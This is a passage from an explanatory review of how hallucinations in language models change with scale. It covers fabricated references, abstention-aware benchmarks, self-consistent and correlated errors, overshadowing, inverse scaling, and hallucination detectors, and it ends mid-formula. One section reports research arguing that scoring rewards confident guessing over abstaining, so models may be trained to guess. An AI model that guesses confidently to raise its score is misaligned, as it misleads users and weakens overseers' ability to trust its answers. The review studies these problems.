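Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and produces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The formula predicts these scores:

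| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold raises its predicted score as much as increasing the number of works on the topic about 1,600-fold. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and size and topic together explain 60%. Training also matters, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22.

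Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it can keep fully separate, so they interfere with one another. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. The curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The kind of wrong reference a model gives depends on how much it recalls. Models that recall almost nothing still make highly repetitive errors, because they fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B, and eight of the model's nine references on political science were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and the name Smith appeared in its references on all 24 topics.

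In the middle of the curve, models often retrieve a real paper but get some of its details wrong. The Llama models show how the mix changes with size. The "in between" column is 100% minus the other two categories.

| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified | "In between" as a share of all flawed references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70B | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
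| 405B | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

If the references in between are near misses, near misses fall from 28% to 15% of all references, even though they make up a growing share of the errors. In people, by contrast, the number of false memories rises with age. The category is also only a rough measure of closeness, because it includes doubtful cases that SourceVerify leaves for a person to judge, and human reviewers found that most of those were not real papers. Some unverified references may be plausible errors too, since a completely invented paper with a sensible title can still fool a reader.

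The highest-scoring models rarely invent references. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 for reference accuracy but 0.81 after the adjustment for relevance, so off-topic references lowered its score more than false details did. Larger models also correctly cite less famous work. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model.

Rare topics remain difficult even for the best model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

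The first author co-founded SourceVerify, which is a reason for some caution. The other four authors compared the service's ratings with those of human reviewers, who agreed on 94% of them. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so it may slightly overstate how many papers models invent. A larger limitation is that the experiment covers one kind of fact and one prompt.

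### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

The prompt instructed models to give only the list, so they had little chance to abstain. When models can abstain, their errors also depend on how readily they guess.

One current test that allows for this is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of closed-book questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports three figures for each model:

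- **Accuracy** is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it got 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy was therefore about 59%, found by solving a − 0.11(100 − a) = 54 for the accuracy a.

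| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but also makes more than four times as many errors, so either model can rank higher. Artificial Analysis found a similar split in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, but ranked third on net score because it got 37% of the questions wrong.

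The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions, so it can rise even when the model makes no more errors. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to all the questions it had declined or only partly answered. Its accuracy would rise to 78%, and it would still get the same 22% wrong. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because wrong answers would be the only failures left.

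A very small model can also have a very low hallucination rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. To get that rate, the model must decline nearly every question it can't answer correctly. Ranking models only by this rate would make small models appear to hallucinate less, even though the difference could come entirely from abstention.

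The best models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top net score was 33 by the following April and 44 by September. The November figures come from a revised test without the questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable. Most of the leading companies don't disclose the size of their models, so these gains can't be credited to scale alone.

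Models may guess partly because tests reward guessing. In OpenAI's 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and leaving a blank earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that leaves a question blank when its answer is uncertain, so developers who optimise for such tests may encourage hallucination.

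The net score changes this incentive. A guess that is right with probability p adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also think that the usual focus on accuracy is probably a major reason leading models still get facts wrong.

### The same wrong answer every time

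Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date each time, and all three were plausible but wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question, they took the model's main answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next word, and then generated 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 other answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

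The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 billion to 70 billion, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

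Even if the total stays steady, large and small models may fail on different questions. A larger model may correct some of the mistakes a smaller model makes consistently, but consistently give a wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Mistakes in the answer keys could also account for some of the total. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer will appear to make a self-consistent error, and scale can't remove these errors.

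Tan and colleagues also tested how well four kinds of detector could tell each type of error from correct answers. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores below are averages over both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

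| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The probability the model gave to the words in its answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across ten answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |

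Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors. For semantic entropy, this follows almost directly from the definition, since it measures variation between answers and these errors were chosen for having none. The other results are more informative. Even the probe, which uses the model's internal activity, scored about 0.1 lower on self-consistent errors. The gap was larger when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, with scores of 0.89 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

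The detector experiment compares types of error within fairly small models, so it doesn't show that any particular error becomes harder to detect as models get larger. But if the errors that disappear in larger models are mainly inconsistent ones, detectors will tend to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Consistency is also different from plausibility. The birthdays were plausible but inconsistent, while Qwen3 8B kept giving the surname Smith whatever the topic. Tan and colleagues did not measure how close the repeated answers were to the truth.

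### The same wrong answer from different models

If errors were random, two models that both got a question wrong would choose the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

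More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the same company had made them. On the Helm leaderboard, their regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the equivalent increase is only from 40% to 45%.

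Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure of similarity is:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In this formula, c_obs is how often two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. More accurate groups had higher values.

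Goel and colleagues describe this as models making more similar mistakes, but κ also rises when models merely get the same questions right. Suppose two models answer the same half of a test correctly and choose at random among nine wrong options on the other half. They would agree on about 56% of all questions, while unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on about 28%. That gives κ = 0.38, although the models share no preference for any wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it includes only questions both models get wrong.

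Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But that figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and it counts an error as shared only if both models repeat it every time. Multiple-choice tests also limit models to a few wrong answers, often ones that the question's author meant to be tempting. Two models are much more likely to pick the same wrong answer from three listed options than to write the same one themselves.

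Two models may share a wrong answer because it is close to the right one, because both learned the same misconception, or because the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, and that more accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to correct. If so, those models' errors would be more plausible, but the agreement rate alone can't confirm this.

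### Mistakes that people make too

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) compared models' errors with those that a theory of human reasoning predicts. In one example, a card game, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. The predicted error is to conclude that Mary must have an ace.

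It doesn't, because Sally could have a king in either case. But about 60% of people say it does. According to the theory, people hold several possibilities in mind and keep the one that best matches the new information. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they drop the second too early.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 logic problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models. They ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A larger share of the higher-ranked models' errors matched the predicted fallacies, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Training computation is a closer measure of scale, and its correlation with this share was 0.49 among the 19 models for which they had estimates.

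The higher-ranked models were no more accurate on these problems, so if a larger share of their errors were fallacies, they should also have produced more fallacies in total. Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend in the total, perhaps because accuracy varied so much between models, from 19% to 92%. The evidence therefore supports a rise in the share of humanlike errors but not in their number.

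This measure is more relevant than repetition or agreement because an error that many people make is plausible in a fairly direct sense. But the problems test logic, and a model can reason like a person without making the same factual mistakes. Richardson and colleagues also note that more capable models may simply have trained on more human reasoning that contains these fallacies.

### Hard questions

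The main contrary evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

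Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and sorted the questions by difficulty using the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, larger models also made more consistent errors, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' results on science and trivia. On the hardest questions, larger models made less consistent errors, though this trend was noisy. They report the same conclusion for GPQA, a harder science test.

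Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size on how consistent errors were. In all the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate. Tan and colleagues' models gave short factual answers, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement.

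Another part may come from what error-incoherence measures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives the same tempting wrong answer the other 20%. In the squared-error version of the calculation, which gave Hägele and colleagues similar results, the total error is 0.40, the squared bias is 0.08 and the variance is 0.32. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is therefore 80%, even though every wrong answer is the same.

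If a model always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A small model that gets a hard question right 10% of the time would score 10%, and a larger one that gets it right half the time would score 50%, even though its errors are no more varied. Accuracy rose fastest with size on the hardest questions, so the larger models' errors there may look more random partly because those models had begun to answer correctly some of the time.

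## Can more knowledge make a language model wrong more often?

It can, when a model learns a general pattern before it learns the exceptions. The model then applies the pattern to the exceptions and gets them wrong. A model that has learned neither rarely makes this error, and one that has learned both avoids it, so the error can become more common for a while even as the model improves overall. Several experiments show such a rise, mostly in small or old models. In other experiments, larger models are misled less often by false associations.

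### A salmon that can fly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how this happens in a very simple neural network (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, 2018). The network receives the name of an item and predicts its properties. In their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can both move, but only the canary can fly and only the salmon can swim. The oak has bark and the rose has petals.

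The network computes its predictions as ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x identifies the item and W₁ and W₂ are two layers of weights. The weights start near zero, and training adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the squared error. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns the data as a set of separate patterns, each with a strength s that reflects how much of the data it explains. The amount of a pattern that the network has learned by time t is:

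a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the small starting value and τ sets the speed of learning. The curve stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning a pattern takes roughly (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀), so the network learns strong patterns first.

With these five properties, the pattern that the two animals share has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The pattern that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1, so it comes later. Writing a₁ and a₂ for the learned amounts of these two patterns, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly is:

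a₁/(2√3) − a₂/2

The animal pattern alone would bring this to 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. The second pattern then brings it back to 0. With a₀ = 0.001, the equation gives these predictions for the salmon, where 1 means that it has the property and 0 that it doesn't:

| Time (in units of τ) | Can move | Can swim | Can fly | Has bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
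| 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The flying salmon is a plausible error, which the network makes because it has learned something true about animals. It never makes the implausible error of giving a salmon bark. Saxe and colleagues compare the flying salmon to children's belief that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from experience. They also prove that a network with a single layer of weights never makes such temporary errors, because it learns all the patterns at nearly the same pace.

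This rise and fall happened over training time in one small network, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of size, but the mathematics suggests a link. The network can learn only as many patterns as it has units between its two layers. With one unit, it would learn the animal pattern and then predict 0.5 for the flying salmon however long it trained, while a network with four units would correct the error. If large language models behave similarly, plausible errors should rise and then fall as models grow, at different sizes for different facts.

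### Common facts that displace rare ones

The most direct evidence that errors become more frequent as models get larger comes from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Overshadowing happens when a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. For example, a model may write "Happy Groundhog Year" because "Happy New Year" is much more common in text than "Happy Groundhog Day".

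*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that these errors increase as the common fact becomes more dominant. The 2025 paper added model size and a formula. It measures the relative hallucination rate:

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt)

R is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, divided by how often it gives the same answer when it is right. If a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, R is 0.5.

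Three quantities affect R in their experiments. P is how many times more often the common fact appears in training. L is the length of the shared wording plus the distinctive part, divided by the length of the distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. S is the size of the model. When the other two stay fixed, each has its own law:

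- **Popularity:** R = α log(P/P₀)
- **Length:** R = β log(L/L₀)
- **Size:** R = γ log(S/S₀)

The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under the third law, every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to R.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on artificial statements built from randomly chosen word fragments, so that they could control exactly what the models learned. When they varied model size, they used five common statements for every rare one and kept L at 5. They then gave existing models further training on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five questions about where an event happened had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". The laws derived from the artificial statements predicted the error rates on the invented facts with an average relative error of 8%.

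This is close to the human pattern, because R counts one tempting error, much as the DRM task counts critical lures. Dividing by the model's success on the common fact doesn't create the rise, either. If larger models recall the common fact at least as well as smaller ones, a higher R means they also give this wrong answer more often in absolute terms. But R leaves out every other wrong answer. A small model with a low R could be failing on the rare prompt by writing nonsense, so total errors might still fall with size.

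The evidence on size is also weaker than the evidence on popularity and length. Pythia is the only family tested at several sizes, and only up to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models come from other families, such as Llama and Mistral, so design differences could explain part of the trend. Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically for the effects of popularity and length, but they hold size constant in that argument. They suggest that larger models compress information more and so merge rare facts into common ones, but they also cite earlier work in which larger models memorised more of their training text. Better memorisation should protect rare facts, so their law can hold only if the influence of common facts grows even faster with size.

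A further experiment suggests that models have often stored the rare fact but fail to use it. Asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, as though the word "African" were missing. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to run the prompt with and without the neglected word and compare the two predictions. For each possible next word y, they use this score, where X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt with the word hidden:

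log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

The subtraction favours answers that depend on the neglected word. On questions about when events happened, it raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 41% to 65% without further training, so the model must already have held some of the answers it had been getting wrong.

A wrong answer's fame does not by itself make models more likely to choose it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions in which models had to choose between two scientists, and measured fame by the scientists' Wikipedia pages. In every model setting, models were wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. Perhaps the models knew enough about famous scientists to rule them out. This doesn't contradict the law of popularity, which concerns how often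 an answer follows a particular wording, not how famous it is. But it shows that a simple measure of fame can't be used in place of P.

### Popular misconceptions

The best-known case of larger models doing worse comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), though it is now mainly of historical interest. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They expected larger models to do worse, since a model that predicts human text better should also predict human mistakes better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

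The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The best model answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

Two features of the test could have exaggerated the trend. First, an answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers, so smaller models may have scored well by giving uninformative ones. The larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which removes that advantage. But no model did significantly better than guessing, so the smaller ones hadn't learned the correct answers either. Second, Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which would lower that model's score. But they had not done this for GPT-Neo/J, and its results showed a similar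 trend.

They also turned each question into ordinary trivia of the same form by changing one to three words. On these control questions, larger models did better in every family. This suggests that the larger models had learned more facts and, it seems, more superstitions, rather than becoming worse at answering questions in general.

Later models did better on TruthfulQA but still scored well below humans when Lin and colleagues added them to their paper. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers, and WebGPT, which searches the web. The original models only imitated text, so a popular falsehood was often the most probable continuation. Training on ratings can reward a true answer over a popular false one. These gains came from new methods, so they don't show what size alone would have done. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a current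 model could score high partly because they were in its training data.

Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes the search for other cases of "inverse scaling", in which performance falls as models grow. In 2022, researchers offered up to $100,000 for important examples. No entry earned the first or second prize, but 11 won a smaller one. Some failures came from imitating undesirable training text, and others from following a familiar pattern when the prompt required something else. On some tasks, performance improved again in still larger models, producing a U-shaped curve. This could happen if models first learned a misleading pattern and later learned when not to use it, although other explanations are possible.

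One example in the article closely resembles the DRM task. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested how well models handle words such as "few" in more than 900 sentences. "Few squirrels gather nails" is a sensible sentence, whereas "few squirrels gather nuts" is false. All the models had trouble predicting sensible endings after "few", and larger models had more trouble. Michaelov suggests that larger models learn a stronger association between squirrels and nuts; he doesn't think they understand "few" less well. In associative-activation theory, stronger links between words likewise increase false memories as children grow up.

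### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model can also make more errors by attempting more questions. Developers train chatbots to abstain when they lack an answer, but whether they abstain seems to depend partly on whether they recognise the name in the question.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal signals of this recognition in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components people can interpret. One component was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another was active for names it could not, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

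The researchers then changed these signals. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and removing that signal from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. However, the experiment measured how strongly an artificial change affects refusals, not how often the signal is wrong in normal use, so it doesn't show that larger models make fewer recognition mistakes.

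Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model acts as an assistant, its "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model says it can't identify his sport. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model said Batkin played a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

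The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model had no correct answer ready. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by a less familiar researcher, Josh Batson. In this case, the model gave a wrong answer because it knew more about Karpathy. If it hadn't known of him, it would have declined to answer.

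Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their tests also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

An invented example shows how this mechanism could produce more errors in a larger model. Suppose a model answers whenever it recognises a name and otherwise abstains. Of 100 names, a small model recognises 20 and answers 10 correctly, so it makes 10 errors. A medium model recognises 60 and answers 35 correctly, so it makes 25 errors. A large model recognises 95 and answers 90 correctly, so it makes 5 errors. Errors rise as long as the number of recognised names grows faster than the number of correct answers.

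Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both across four sizes of a Polish model family. The questions covered famous, obscure and invented people and places. At every size, measures of internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Factual accuracy, which Brzezinka measured only for athletes, was very low in the smallest model and rose sharply with size:

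| Model size | Separation of famous from invented names (1 is perfect) | Famous athletes with all five answers fully correct, of 42 | With all five correct on the key facts, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 or higher | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.95 or higher | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 or higher | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.95 or higher | 19 | 33 |

Recognition of these famous names had already peaked in the smallest model, so larger models could only narrow the gap. The signal also separated famous people from real but obscure ones at every size. A much larger model might recognise the obscure names too, and for those names the gap could widen before it narrows.

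None of these three studies tests whether false recognition stops larger models from abstaining more often than it stops smaller ones. Brzezinka's models abstained too rarely to show this. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. A test would need several sizes of a model that often abstains, and names that the model recognises but can't describe.

Tests on software code come closer to this. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) compared requests that are impossible in theory with requests involving plausible names, such as a software package that nobody published. The hallucination rate on the theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. Size made little difference on the plausible names. In one comparison, the rate was 80% for a larger model and 79% for a smaller one. The exception was MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion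 parameters, at 31%. In most of these models, the number of plausible errors stayed about the same while their share of all errors grew.

### Misleading words in the prompt

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word merely because it has just appeared. It found that mentioning a related word in the prompt misled larger models less than smaller ones. If richer knowledge of meaning generally made models more likely to choose related words wrongly, the larger models should have been misled more.

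Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. For a word w, the effect of adding some text before a question is:

Δ(w) = logit(w with the text) − logit(w without it)

The researchers tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, using four kinds of added text. For example, if "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before a question about Germany's capital, Δ(Munich) measures how much the false claim raises the wrong answer's score. The last column gives the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, with the added text in place.

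| Added text | Example | Boost to the wrong word, smallest → largest | Right answer's lead, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Irrelevant fact | The water is warm. | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random word | Calculator. | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

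The boost, E, follows a power law, E = aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b is −0.33 for false claims and −0.13 for related facts, but +0.09 for irrelevant facts and +0.22 for random words. A tenfold increase in size cuts the boost from a false claim by about half and raises the boost from a random word by about two-thirds. The exponents had the same signs in the Pythia family.

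Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are less influenced by false claims but more influenced by irrelevant words. A random word does get a larger boost in a larger model, but the right answer's lead over it also grows, from 5.54 in the smallest model to 8.24 in the largest. The largest model is therefore less likely to output "Calculator" in place of "Berlin".

The related facts are the closest match to a DRM list, because they are true and suggest a plausible wrong answer. After the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the smallest model typically favors "Paris" over "Berlin", while the largest favors "Berlin" by a wide margin. These models had learned the right answers from many training texts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models had few chances to learn the rare fact. That may be why larger models did better in this experiment and worse in theirs.

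### When should exact memory win?

Let G be the chance that a general pattern suggests a particular wrong answer, and V the chance that exact memory of the right answer overrides it. The rate of this plausible error is G × (1 − V), the same form as the earlier model of association and monitoring in children. If G is twice as high in a larger language model, the error rate rises unless 1 − V, the chance that exact memory fails to override the pattern, falls by at least half.

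| Invented figures | G | V, frequent exception | Errors | V, rare exception | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 10% | 18% | 0% | 20% |
| Medium model | 80% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 76% |
| Large model | 95% | 95% | 5% | 30% | 67% |

Both kinds of error rise and then fall, but errors on the rare exception persist for much longer. G can't exceed 100%, so once a model has fully learned a pattern, any further change must come from exact memory. This suggests looking for a reversal where models are still learning the pattern, or where its exceptions are so rare that even large models seldom memorise them.

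Saxe and colleagues' equation gives an idea of how much rarity could slow learning. In their network, with the same starting value as before, a pattern of strength 0.1 takes almost seven times as long to learn as a pattern of strength 1. Until the weaker pattern is learned, nothing corrects the broader one. Smith and colleagues' results on scholarly references suggest that larger models do eventually learn rarer facts, since recall improved with model size on both obscure and popular topics.

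The same balance may explain why adults don't outgrow the DRM error. They have had decades to learn how *bed* and *rest* relate to *sleep*, but they hear each list only once, so they have little chance to memorize it exactly. Football fans who study a list of team names are in a similar position. Most facts that people ask a language model about appear many times in its training text, so the model has far more chances to memorize them exactly. The closest counterpart to a DRM list would be a fact that appears once and contradicts a pattern the model has seen thousands of times.

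## Are larger models' errors harder for automatic detectors to catch?

In general, larger models' errors are probably not harder for automatic detectors to catch. The most direct evidence that they are harder comes from an experiment whose score falls whenever errors become rarer, even if each error is as easy to spot as before. Studies using scores without this problem mostly find that detection stays about the same or improves slightly as models grow. But averages can hide differences between kinds of error, and detectors do badly on wrong answers that come from what a model has learned about a subject.

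### Models trained only on facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as an album, the relation "has the track" and a song title. This let them know exactly what each model had seen. To test a model, they gave it the first two parts and had it write the third. They counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data.

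The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters. When trained on the smallest dataset, 1% of the graph, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong. Every model got at least half of the unseen facts wrong, since many of those facts, such as song titles, can't be worked out from others.

On a fixed set of facts, larger models that trained for longer made fewer errors. Adding facts without enlarging the model raised the error rate, because there was more to memorise and each fact appeared only once in each pass through the data. Getting the error rate down to 5% required at least 20 passes and a model about ten times larger than is usually recommended for that amount of data. The long training also tended to make models worse on unseen facts. Always choosing the most probable answer lowered the error rate from 5% to about 1.5%, but the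 model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several.

Hron and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each model, using five of its answers to every question. Some detectors judged the whole answer, while others used the model's internal activity to find where an answer first went wrong. For each task, the researchers either added a small trainable layer to the frozen model or retrained all of its weights, and full retraining worked better.

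The detectors were more accurate on larger models, but Hron and colleagues rightly distrust that result. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. They instead used recall, the share of errors that a detector catches, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Flagging more answers raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) summarizes this trade-off, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC-PR was highest for the smallest models and lowest for the largest, so Hron and colleagues concluded that more powerful models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

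### Why rarer errors lower the score

Hron and colleagues state that AUC-PR does not depend on the base rate of errors, but it does. If r is the base rate, T the share of errors that a detector catches and F the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

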